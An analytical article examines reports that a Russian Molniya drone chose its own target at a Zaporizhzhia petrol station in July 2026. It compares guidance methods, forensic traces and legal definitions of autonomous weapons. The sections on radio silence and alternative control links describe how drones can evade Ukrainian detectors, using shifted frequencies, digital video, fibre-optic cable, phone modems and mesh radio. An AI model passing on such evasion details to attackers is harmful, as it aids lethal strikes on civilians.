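# The evidence that a Russian drone chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia

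## What happened at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, and what did the New York Times report?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian attack drone exploded at or beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine close to the front line, and killed three civilians. On 24 August the New York Times reported that the drone had flown without an operator. According to the newspaper, people had programmed it to fly to that station, where its onboard software was to choose which object to strike without a person confirming the choice.

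Everything here about the New York Times article comes from other outlets' accounts of it, mainly Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and a report by The Insider. Meduza and The Insider are independent Russian outlets that publish from abroad.

Russia and Ukraine both fight with small, cheap attack drones in very large numbers. An operator usually watches the drone's video and steers it until it hits something, in most cases over a radio link. Some drones also carry image-recognition software for the last stretch of the flight. The operator marks a vehicle or a building on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course for it. Meduza notes that, until now, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision. The report from Zaporizhzhia drew attention because it described a drone whose target no person had picked.

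### The attacks of 6 July

Russian forces had been striking Ukrainian petrol stations for weeks. By 1 July, authorities in four regions, including Zaporizhzhia, were reporting such attacks almost daily, according to Aaj News' *Russia attacks retail fuel stations in Ukraine, killing one, official says* (2026). In early June, a drone had injured an employee at a station in Zaporizhzhia. That strike set the station's liquefied gas tanks on fire, according to a Ukrainian interior ministry statement carried by UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* (2026).

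The city was under heavy attack in other ways too. Jet-powered drones damaged a meat plant on 2 July, guided bombs killed one person at a factory on 3 July, and a drone strike on a parcel office that evening killed an employee. The night before the petrol station attack, Russia fired 68 missiles and 351 drones at Kyiv and the surrounding region. The reports from Zaporizhzhia on 6 July are short. Nearly all relay Telegram posts from the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, or from the State Emergency Service, Ukraine's fire and rescue agency, so there are fewer independent accounts than reports.

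An early one appeared at 09:57. Sotskova (2026), in *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя*, wrote for the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal that Fedorov had first warned residents about drones and some twenty minutes later reported explosions. He then said that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since morning. He used the plural, and he added that one of the strikes had injured three people, by preliminary information. He mentioned no deaths. (The article's opening line puts the attack on 5 July, which is a slip, since its date and the rest of its account fit 6 July.)

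At 16:33, Shpodareva (2026) reported the first death in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, citing the emergency service's statement that a drone had hit a petrol station, killing a woman and injuring ten people. The strike had also damaged the station and several cars. At 17:23, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) gave the same figures and included the rescuers' warning that the number of injured might change.

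At 21:22 that evening, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported Fedorov's new count of two dead (an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man) and nine injured. The emergency service gave the same totals. Shpodareva (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, listed the injured as five women, three men and an eight-year-old boy, and reported that five of them were in hospital. The afternoon and evening counts both add up to eleven people. The simplest explanation is that one of the ten people first counted as injured had died, though a recount at the scene could have produced the same numbers.

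### The three people who died

The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza gives the same ages but no names.

The official reports of 6 July list only two deaths. The next day Terajima (2026), in *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 88 in Ukraine over past day*, reported Fedorov's combined figures for the city and the surrounding region: three killed and 28 wounded. Romanchenko, in *Over the past 24 hours, Russian troops have attacked a number of*, gave the same toll and also reported 1,163 strikes on 45 settlements in the region. Neither connects the third death to the petrol station. A weekly chronicle, Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026), also lists three dead and 28 injured, among them the 18-year-old woman and the eight-year-old boy. It puts them under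 7 July, apparently because the regional total came out that morning.

Karpii may therefore be the third person in the regional figure, if he died of his injuries overnight. But there were more than a thousand strikes in the region in a day, so the third person could also have been killed elsewhere, in which case Karpii died later. The evidence for his death in the station strike is the New York Times's reporting in August, whereas officials announced the other two deaths on the day itself. This small gap in the public record of the toll doesn't affect the question of how the drone reached the station.

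### The Molniya

Meduza identifies the drone as a Molniya (Russian for "lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood, foam and aluminium tube that destroys itself on impact. Figures vary by version, but it has a range of some tens of kilometres, enough to reach Zaporizhzhia from the front, and a warhead of a few kilograms. The Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia sends against cities all over Ukraine, carries a charge roughly ten times as heavy or more.

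An operator normally steers the Molniya by radio, using video from its onboard camera. Jamming can cut the link, and so can buildings or the curve of the earth once the drone descends, which is when the operator most needs the video. A drone that could finish the attack by itself would avoid this problem, and nobody would have to steer each aircraft.

The small warhead also makes propane tanks, the reported target, a plausible choice, whether a person or the drone made it. A few kilograms of explosive will wreck cars and kill people standing near them, but will do little damage to a whole petrol station. The same charge can start a large fire if it hits a tank of pressurised gas, as the June strike in the city had shown.

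Meduza illustrates its article with a picture of a soldier preparing to launch a Molniya-2, a later version of the design, but does not specify which version exploded on 6 July. The Insider does not name the type of drone.

### What the newspaper reported

People chose the petrol station. According to Meduza's account of the article, an operator programs the drone before the flight to go to a specific place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, software trained to recognise certain kinds of object selects the final target there. Meduza gives propane tanks as an example of such objects, while The Insider reports that the system had been trained to recognise them.

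According to The Insider, the drone then failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching its intended target. Meduza leaves this part out.

Headlines made the finding sound broader than it was. Meduza's headline calls the drone "fully autonomous", and the article opens by describing a drone guided entirely by artificial intelligence, but it later explains that a person decides where the drone will go. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, a short summary for the news site Semafor, uses the same phrase and reports that experts believe these to be the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. According to the New York Times's sources, the drone followed instructions until the end of its flight, when the software chose which object to hit at a station people had already selected.

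These accounts name a gas tank as the kind of target, and none of them claims that the software picked out the three people who died. Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died because they were near where the drone exploded. If The Insider is right about the building, the software was meant to guide the drone somewhere else.

The two main accounts also differ in how much they assert about this particular flight. Meduza describes how investigators believe drones of this kind work, while The Insider writes that this one selected its own target in the final stretch. A collision with a building could have happened whether or not the drone's software had chosen a target. The software may have already found a tank and steered straight at it with a building in the way, or the drone may still have been on its programmed approach and flying too low. It is safer to say only that people sent the drone to the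 station and that it was built to pick its final target there by itself.

The finding comes from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people and of other Molniyas that struck the city. They cited the lack of antennas and radio signals, a small Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, and the terrain images and program code stored on such a computer.

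### Where the reports of the strike differ

Some of the differences between the accounts are trivial. Officials gave the young woman's age as 18 and later accounts give 19, which could be a birthday or an error. The injured boy was reported to be 11 in the afternoon and eight by the evening. Despite the difference in the woman's age, the July reports and the August article clearly concern the same strike. Both say a drone killed a woman of 18 or 19 and a man of 41 at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July.

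It is harder to tell which of the day's strikes caused the deaths. The emergency service attributed them to the morning's drone attack. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, which cites Fedorov, puts the strike in the afternoon. One reason to prefer the service's version is that it had crews at the scene, and Pryamyi may have taken the time from when the governor's post appeared. But the morning reports list three people injured in one strike, while the afternoon reports, several hours later, list eleven casualties. A later strike on another station would explain the increase, as would a slow count after a single strike late in the morning. KP.UA's headline says Russia attacked a petrol station in the city "again", and the rescuers it quotes refer to strikes in the plural, so the early totals may combine the injured from more than one place.

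The time of the strike matters for linking evidence to the explosion, though it doesn't affect what the fatal drone was able to do. Meduza reports that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, that the drones came in waves, and that some of those equipped with artificial intelligence blew up while others landed without detonating. An observation of one group, or a computer taken from one wreck, is direct evidence about the deaths only if investigators can place it in the right wave. A published time and street address for the deadly strike would make that much easier for outsiders to check.

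The accounts also differ on where the drone came down. Fedorov said on the day of the attack that it had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars, and the emergency service listed the station itself as damaged. The Insider, following the newspaper, reported that it exploded near the station after failing to clear a building. Both may be true, because Fedorov's Ukrainian word, *terytoriia*, covers the whole plot, and a drone that struck a building at its edge could easily have thrown fragments across the forecourt. A governor posting within hours of an attack also had no reason to distinguish a hit on the station from an explosion a few metres short of it.

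A direct hit on a propane tank would have been some evidence that the drone was aiming at it, although an operator could also have steered it there. An explosion among parked cars or against a neighbouring building provides no such evidence, so the case that the propane tanks were the intended target depends on what investigators found in the drone's computer.

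## What would count as the drone choosing its own target?

A drone can reach a propane tank at a petrol station in four ways, all of which would cause much the same damage. They differ in who or what picks the tank and how late a person can still change that choice. Testing the finding that software was meant to choose the fatal drone's target requires knowing how the alternatives work and what evidence each would leave in the wreckage.

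### Four ways to hit one tank

An operator ordinarily flies a Molniya remotely, usually over a radio link. Commanders may have assigned the station, but the operator picks the tank on the screen and can still turn away in the last seconds if a car pulls up beside it.

With operator-locked guidance, the decision comes slightly earlier, when the operator marks a tank on the video and hands the steering to software. How much earlier depends on the distance at which the software can recognise a target. On Ukrainian drones that distance grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Once the operator has marked the tank, jamming no longer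 matters much. The US-based Institute for the Study of War (2025) was referring to this kind of arrangement when it wrote that drones with machine-learning features still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

With preset guidance, a person chooses the target before launch, perhaps a day earlier. They study a map or satellite photograph of the station, pick one tank, and enter its coordinates or load a picture of it. The drone only has to find that tank, though software may recognise it at the end of the flight. The drone can find it without satellite signals by scene matching, which compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar and the technology site AIN, reports that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used this technique in the 1980s. It also reports that the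 Molniya now has a version of it, in a module called Susanin that needs only a cheap single-board computer the size of a credit card.

In autonomous target selection, people choose the station and the kinds of object to hit there, then launch the drone. As it approaches, an object detector searches the camera's view for those kinds of object and gives each one it finds a confidence score. The software selects one and steers the drone into it. If two propane tanks stand side by side, nobody knows before the flight which one the drone will hit. People still set the conditions under which the system will apply force. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, calls these conditions a "target profile". At the station, the profile might cover any object within 50 metres of certain coordinates that the detector scores as a propane tank with enough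 confidence.

The difference between preset guidance and autonomous selection can be small. If the station had only one tank, the planners knew this, and nothing nearby resembled it, a drone trained to find tanks could hit only the one they had in mind, and its detector would be little more than a homing aid. If there were several tanks, or a gas lorry on the forecourt that the detector might accept as a target, the software would have to choose which to hit. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions how many tanks the station had.

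The target gives little reason to suspect autonomy. Molfar and AIN argue that full autonomy is valuable because it lets a drone hunt moving targets across an area without an elaborate communications network. Otherwise, a drone with no link can only hit objects whose coordinates its users already know. A petrol station is such an object, so preset guidance would be enough. A detector might still help, because scene matching could leave the drone several metres off target, and a Molniya's small warhead has to land very close to one of the station's tanks to set it on fire. Testing is another possible motive. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia has been trying out autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Large, stationary tanks are an obvious target for practice.

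### What each way should leave behind

The table shows what investigators could expect to find, based on what each method needs to work. A real drone may not match it exactly, because a builder can leave unused parts and files on board.

| Trace | Remote piloting | Operator-locked guidance | Preset guidance | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna for a control link | Yes, unless the drone trails a fibre-optic cable | Yes, with the same exception | Not needed | Not needed |
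| Radio emissions | Video, up to the strike | Video, at least until the operator marks the tank | None needed | None needed |
| Onboard computer | A basic flight controller is enough | One able to follow an object in video | A modest one, if the drone uses scene matching | One able to run an object detector |
| Stored ground images | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if the drone uses scene matching | Yes, if the drone uses scene matching |
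| Picture of one particular target | No | Perhaps a crop from the video, saved when the operator marked the tank | Yes, or else its exact coordinates | Not needed |
| List of target classes | Not needed | Possible, if software suggests targets to the operator | Not needed | Yes |
| Flight log | Steering commands until the strike | An operator's mark, then steering by software | A route to an end point fixed before launch | Detections with scores, then a turn towards one of them |

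A missing antenna counts heavily against remote piloting. It also counts against operator-locked guidance, because the operator has to see the station to mark a target. (A drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no antenna, but it leaves a spool and a trail of fibre.) But a missing antenna doesn't help investigators tell whether someone picked the tank before launch or the drone selected it autonomously. Neither method needs an antenna, so its absence is about equally likely under both. The same is true of radio silence, and finding more Molniyas without antennas wouldn't settle the question.

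Stored ground images have the same weakness, since both kinds of drone have to find the station. The computer is slightly more informative. Molfar and AIN consider a small hobbyist-type board enough to navigate and hold a course to a marked target, but they describe the Jetson Orin as a module that lets a drone detect and classify objects. Even so, a drone with a computer that can run a detector may be using it for something else.

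The remaining evidence would be in the software. Coordinates or a picture of one particular tank would point to preset guidance, while a list of target classes would point to autonomous selection, particularly if investigators also found the code that picks one detection and passes it to the steering. The outlets that retold the New York Times article describe the targets in slightly different words. The Insider writes of categories of objects and Meduza of kinds of targets, but *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, has "target templates". A template could be a picture of one specific tank, which would suit preset guidance. But the same sentence describes algorithms trained to recognise the templates, so it more likely means classes, and the odd word may come from translation.

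A class list alone doesn't show that a drone chose its own target. Software for operator-locked guidance can also have one, because some systems highlight likely targets on the screen for the operator to choose from. A missing control link rules out this explanation, since there is no operator to choose. The case for autonomous selection therefore needs both findings from the same aircraft.

Even then some doubt remains about a particular flight, because a sensible designer would give the drone coordinates to dive on if the detector found nothing. One aircraft could therefore hold the files for both preset guidance and autonomous selection. A flight log would show which one controlled the drone in its last seconds on 6 July, but the accounts of the newspaper's article don't mention a log.

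Witness accounts or footage of a drone's behaviour can sometimes substitute for a log. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that another Russian drone, the V2U, is probably fully autonomous, based partly on its missing communication parts and its onboard computer, and partly on its behaviour in combat, including what looked like independent selection of targets. If a drone turns towards a lorry that arrived after take-off, nobody can have entered that lorry's position beforehand. This test doesn't work for the propane tanks, because they were there before take-off and planners could have entered their position.

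### The official definitions

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person launches it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not know the exact target, time or place of the strike. A drone that searches the station for any propane tank fits this definition, even though its user knows it will strike somewhere on the forecourt, but a drone given the coordinates of one tank does not, because its user knows the target before launch.

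US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued on 25 January 2023, does not bind Russia, but writers on the subject often use its terms. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. "Operator" here means a person, as Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes some homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that the users' tactics make it likely that nothing else will enter the seeker's view.

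The drone's makers could argue under that last provision that planners had selected the station's tanks as a group and sent the drone where its camera would see no others. This argument works only if the planners knew the tanks were there and intended the drone to attack those particular tanks. If they chose only a petrol station and left the software to find whatever tanks were there, the drone would be autonomous under the directive.

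Diplomats in Geneva have argued over nearly the same question in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. It added that a system can still fit this description if a person sets the parameters of the target.

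By June 2026 the draft also had an exemption for preselected targets. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a commentary published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, the exemption applied when people determined the specific target. A system still counted as autonomous if they determined only a set of potential targets or the characteristics of such targets.

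In the group's final week, delegations argued over whether the exemption should refer to a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records Bangladesh's delegate warning that a "specific group" might let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. Bangladesh wanted people to determine each target. Ireland called the exemption a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes more out of date the longer the weapon is in flight. Planners who sent a drone to a petrol station could know where the fuel tanks were, but not who would be filling up when it arrived.

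On 4 September, the last day, the chair stated for the record that a "specific group" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system decides what to strike does not exempt the system. The source for this is an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official document. By this reading, the drone would count as a lethal autonomous weapon if its target was "propane tanks at a petrol station", which would be a class, but might not if its target was "the two tanks behind that building", which would be a specific group.

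The chair also stressed that the paragraph, which by then used the words "is capable of", applies to a system based on what it can do, whatever its designers' purpose. According to The Insider, a building got in the fatal drone's way. Under this definition, if the drone could select a tank without an operator, it was an autonomous weapon even if it crashed before selecting one. But whether it chose its target depends on what happened during the flight, which the definitions can't establish.

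The group adopted its report by consensus that night. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia was among those that welcomed it. But at a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

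The characterisation is not binding. In November the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's report from the conference, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

### Weapons that already picked within a class

Some older weapons already choose one object from a class. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles while searching for a target), attacks radars. Sari describes how it works in the Lieber Institute commentary. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the radar signals it detects to a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives at a radar whose signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

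With the Harpy, much as at the petrol station, people choose the area and the class of target, and the weapon picks the individual object. If anything, the Harpy has more freedom, because its patrol area is far larger than a forecourt. Sari treats the Harpy as a weapon that selects its own targets, so it would be odd to say a Molniya doesn't just because people chose the station.

The difference is the class of target. An air-defence radar is a military object by its nature and can be identified by its transmissions. A propane tank is normally civilian and looks the same whoever uses the gas, and people at a petrol station cannot stop an attack by switching it off, as a radar crew might. The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb is a closer technical match, because it compares its camera images with target types whose features it has learned. Sari notes that such features are only proxies for the legally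 relevant ones. A cylinder's shape and colour may show that it is a gas tank, but not that it is a lawful target.

The ICRC wants the UN text to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that other objects may have reverted to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. This limit would rule out a petrol station as a target, however accurate the detector was. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained such a limit, but the draft that went into the final session did not.

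### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Several outlets called the drone fully autonomous, while others objected to the phrase or qualified it. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi pointed out that human operators still appear to program the mission, the route and the general target area, and that the drone did not make every battlefield decision itself.

The objection has considerable merit. People put civilians in danger when they decided to send explosives to a working petrol station in a city. Which of the two tanks the drone then headed for would have made little difference to anyone standing between them. Sari, who does not defend the Russian strike, gives the objection some support in the Lieber Institute commentary, arguing that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate identifying or selecting a target, because people define the target class, build the profile and set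 the confidence a match must reach. By that reasoning, no weapon would be "fully autonomous" in the strict sense.

The reply is that the definitions already allow for this. Their drafters assumed that people would choose an area and a class of target, and asked who selects the particular object. Sari's analysis of the duty to verify targets explains why that step matters so much. Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to check that the particular thing they are about to hit is a lawful target. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle in view is one. People who preselect a target can complete the check before launch, but if the weapon selects the target, its software has to do the last part. At Zaporizhzhia, if the reported account is right, nobody could look at the object in the camera's view and check whether it was a tank,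 or who was next to it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate who is responsible from how the drone should be classified. People chose the station, which is a strong reason to hold them responsible for the deaths, and the GGE on LAWS draft explicitly rules out passing responsibility to machines. But their choice is a weak reason to deny that the drone was an autonomous weapon. The word "fully" in "fully autonomous" is misleading because it suggests a drone that roamed the city looking for victims, which none of the official definitions requires.

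The other popular phrase, that the deaths occurred "without a human in the loop", does not by itself show whether the software chose anything. In the usual scheme, which Molfar and AIN set out, a human in the loop makes the final decision to attack, a human on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. A drone with no control link leaves people out of the loop from launch onwards, but so does one flying to the exact coordinates of a tank that an officer picked from a photograph. Ruberry's summary for Semafor would therefore also be true of a drone with preset guidance.

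## What do the missing antenna and the radio silence show?

Investigators noticed early on that the drones striking Zaporizhzhia had video cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza. None of the six or so drones in the fatal drone's group was transmitting radio signals.

ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the New York Times article, reports that the missing antennas and the Nvidia computers led air-defence commanders to assume that an autonomous system was controlling the drones. Further investigation supported the assumption. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) is more cautious. It calls the missing antennas and the computers together "one indication" of autonomy, and doesn't mention the radio silence.

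A camera is of little use on an attack drone unless someone or something uses its pictures, so either software on board was using them or the drone was sending them to an operator by a route that investigators missed.

### How a Molniya gives itself away

An ordinary Molniya depends on two radio signals. The operator's ground station sends steering commands to the drone, and a transmitter on the drone sends back video from its camera. The video is easier to pick up because it comes from an approaching aircraft in the open sky, while the commands come from a station behind Russian lines. The drone also has to keep sending video, because the operator can't steer without it.

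Much of this video is analogue and unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver can watch it and see where the drone is heading and what its pilot is aiming at (Syzov, 2026, *Новий кишеньковий гаджет України спрямовує камери російських дронів проти них самих*). In November, Livingstone (2026) reported on one such receiver, the pocket-sized D-Vision SDR, in *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time*. According to InternetUA's *Російські "Молнії" більше не сховаються* (2026), it scans from 500 megahertz to 8.7 gigahertz and picks up analogue video on frequencies up to 6 gigahertz from as far as 10 kilometres away. A Molniya flies at up to about 90 kilometres an hour, according to figures in razomua.media's *86 "Molniya" in January*. At that speed, detecting one 10 kilometres away gives a little under seven minutes' warning.

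Simpler detectors raise an alarm when they find a video signal. Direction-finding equipment can also take a bearing on the transmitter, and two bearings from different places give its position. Both work only if someone is listening on the right frequency, and by June 2026 Russia was changing the frequencies. Podzihun (2026), in *Детектори не бачать такі дрони*, reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist with the call sign Flash who was then advising Ukraine's defence minister. He said Molniyas had begun sending video at 4.1 to 4.5 gigahertz, where most detectors worked badly or not at all, and warned troops that trusting a detector could get them killed.

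So four weeks before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a quiet detector was already poor evidence that a Molniya was flying without an operator.

### The finds before 6 July

On 1 July Beskrestnov described a different case, in which a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site he did not name. It carried only a camera and a computer, according to InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026). He had seen the same arrangement on the V2U and called its appearance on the Molniya a bad sign. He asked anyone who found similar wreckage to tell him or their commanders.

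Two days later he published a picture of what he called the autonomous version of the Molniya with AI. He wrote that Russia had begun using it on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia and that a drone detector "no longer saves you". According to DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026), he added that the military was working out countermeasures without publicity.

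Beskrestnov published these posts before the fatal strike on the petrol station, so he can't have fitted his description to it. His description closely matches what investigators said about the wreckage in August. Meduza also reports that before 6 July Ukraine had found drones with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna.

The posts are much weaker evidence about who chose the targets. On 1 July Beskrestnov forecast a move towards drones that would navigate, search for a target and attack entirely by themselves. By 3 July he was calling the aircraft autonomous, but the reports of his posts mention no program code or stored files that might explain the change. He may have known more than he published, but a camera, a computer and a missing antenna would have been enough to suggest the label. He also gave no figure for "mass" use. His remark about detectors seems to follow from the design,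 since a detector can't pick up a drone with no transmitter, and it is little evidence of how widely anyone had tried detectors against these drones.

### Other ways to reach an operator

A fibre-optic cable would explain all of the radio evidence. A drone of this kind unwinds a thin glass fibre from a reel as it flies, and the fibre carries video to the pilot and steering commands to the drone. The pilot can therefore steer it until it hits without either of them sending a radio signal.

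Russia was developing Molniyas controlled by fibre-optic cable. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Beskrestnov observed in September 2025 that Russian forces were finishing tests of them. He expected them to reach targets up to 20 kilometres away, with a smaller warhead and a shorter range than the radio version. On the day of the Zaporizhzhia deaths, Lenta.ru's *В России разработали проводной аналог «Молнии»* (2026) relayed a report by the Russian state news agency TASS that the Alfa design bureau had developed a fibre-optic counterpart to the Molniya. Within three days Beskrestnov was writing about Russian plans to mass-produce one with a range of 50 kilometres, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни тестують аналог "Молнії" на оптоволокні з дальністю до 50 кілометрів* (2026). *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) found a Chinese supplier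 offering reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market.

Cable-guided Molniyas seem to have been rare in July, though. Beskrestnov reported a marked increase only on 19 November, in NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), and said that the first attempts a year earlier had not led to widespread use. Each cable-guided drone would also have left a reel in its wreckage and a strand of cable across roofs, roads and fields towards the front, so a group of six would have left six strands over a populated city.

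Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a cable. Beskrestnov described the earlier drone as having "only a camera and a computer," which rules out a cable on that aircraft if the list is complete. Ukrainian drone experts know cable-guided drones well, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a reel. The fatal drone's collision with a building is also weak evidence against a cable. Beskrestnov expected a cable's sharp picture to let operators fly low and steer around obstacles, though pilots with a good picture also crash.

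**A mobile-network modem** is harder to rule out. With a modem and a SIM card, a drone could send its video through the city's phone masts to an operator anywhere with an internet connection. It would transmit on phone frequencies, among the signals of thousands of phones, so a detector that looks for drone video would probably miss it. The antenna can be a few centimetres long, and a builder could put it inside the fuselage, since foam and plywood let radio waves through.

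The modem itself would be easier to find, especially in a drone that landed without exploding. It would need a circuit board, a SIM card and a connection to the camera or computer. Phone companies might also have a record of a device that crossed the city at 90 kilometres an hour and disappeared from the network when the drone exploded. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a modem or a check of phone records. The best evidence against a modem is again Beskrestnov's short list of parts, and the investigators had whole drones to take apart. A published inventory of one of those drones would show whether it carried a modem.

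A Molniya could plausibly have carried **a satellite terminal**, because Russia had used them on these drones only months before. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 13, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reported that Russian forces had begun putting terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on the Molniya-2. *Russians strike 50 km from front line with Molniya drones* (Levytska, 2026) reported that by the end of January, Molniyas with Starlink had struck a road about 50 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine then introduced registration of Starlink terminals, according to razomua.media.

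Radio monitoring could easily miss a satellite link, because Starlink terminals transmit upwards at around 14 gigahertz, well above the range of the D-Vision receiver. The terminal itself is easier to spot, because it is a flat panel about the size of a laptop. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Sappers Uncover Mining of Starlink Terminals by Russian Strike UAVs* describes one that survived on a Molniya some 40 kilometres from the front. The investigators reported no antenna for an operator, and they are very unlikely to have missed such a panel on a largely intact drone. A satellite link is therefore the easiest alternative to reject, even though neither of the two main accounts mentions satellites.

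An explosion can't explain all the missing antennas, because some of the drones that lacked them had failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukraine had also found the same design before 6 July. The wreckage of the fatal drone alone couldn't settle the question, because a few kilograms of explosive went off inside its light airframe and might well have destroyed a thin antenna.

A hidden antenna is a better objection. A flat one inside a wing would be invisible from outside, and the wording in Meduza and The Insider concerns antennas, without saying whether investigators also looked for the radios they would serve. An antenna does nothing without a receiver or a transmitter, however, and these need power and wiring. Anyone who opened the drone to remove its computer would have had a good chance of noticing them. (Both accounts refer to antennas for an operator, so the drones may still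 have had one for satellite navigation. That would help a drone find the station but would not let anyone steer it.)

The main weakness of the radio silence as evidence is that the drone may have transmitted **outside the monitored bands**. Russia had already moved Molniya video to frequencies that most Ukrainian detectors covered badly. It was also replacing analogue video with digital, which receivers built for analogue pictures can't show. In *Російські дрони "Молнія" переходять на цифровий зв'язок*, Zhorov (2026) reports that by September Beskrestnov was increasingly finding digital transmitters on Molniyas. Beskrestnov wanted Ukraine to upgrade its equipment so that it could at least detect such a drone and its bearing without decoding the picture.

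An operator could also have controlled the drone by mesh radio, in which each drone relays signals for the others so that the operator can reach an aircraft beyond the range of a direct link. A group of six drones would suit a mesh well. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* names mesh networks and Starlink as the main connections used in Russia's long-range drone strikes in early 2026.

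Meduza's statement that none of the six was transmitting therefore needs supporting detail, but neither Meduza nor The Insider says who was listening, with what equipment, on which frequencies or for how much of the flight. The length of time matters because an operator could mark a target from a kilometre away and then switch the transmitter off, leaving the drone silent for only about its last 40 seconds.

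The wreckage makes up for much of what radio monitoring could miss. A drone sending video on an unusual frequency still has a transmitter and an antenna, which investigators could find in an intact wreck. Investigators taking a quick look at the wreckage would miss a well-hidden antenna for ordinary Molniya video, but the monitors should have heard its signal. Most alternatives fail one of these two checks. Only a cable or a phone modem might pass both, because a cable needs no radio and a modem has a small antenna and a signal that is hard to pick out among the city's phones. Those two alternatives would be the most useful for investigators to rule out publicly.

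### What the group and the waves add

A broken transmitter could explain one silent drone, but almost certainly not six flying together, so the size of the group helps to rule out an accident. It does much less to rule out a transmission that monitors couldn't detect. If the six shared a design, they also shared its frequency, and equipment that missed one would have missed them all.

The only evidence in Meduza's account about the fatal drone's own radio behaviour comes from the silent group. The clearest evidence about antennas comes from other aircraft, which survived in better condition. Investigators could have linked the fatal drone to the group by following it on radar or from the ground, but Meduza does not explain how they did it.

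Russia launched the drones in waves, which makes remote piloting a little less likely but doesn't help show whether a drone picked its own target or flew to one already set. A person can steer only one Molniya at a time, so six in the air at once would normally need six operators and six video channels that don't interfere with each other. A crew whose drones need no steering can launch them as fast as it can prepare them. But Russia has enough operators to send several piloted drones at once, and waves of attacks were common in this war long before anyone reported a drone choosing its own target. Shaheds have attacked Ukrainian cities in large numbers for years, mostly by flying to coordinates that people entered before launch.

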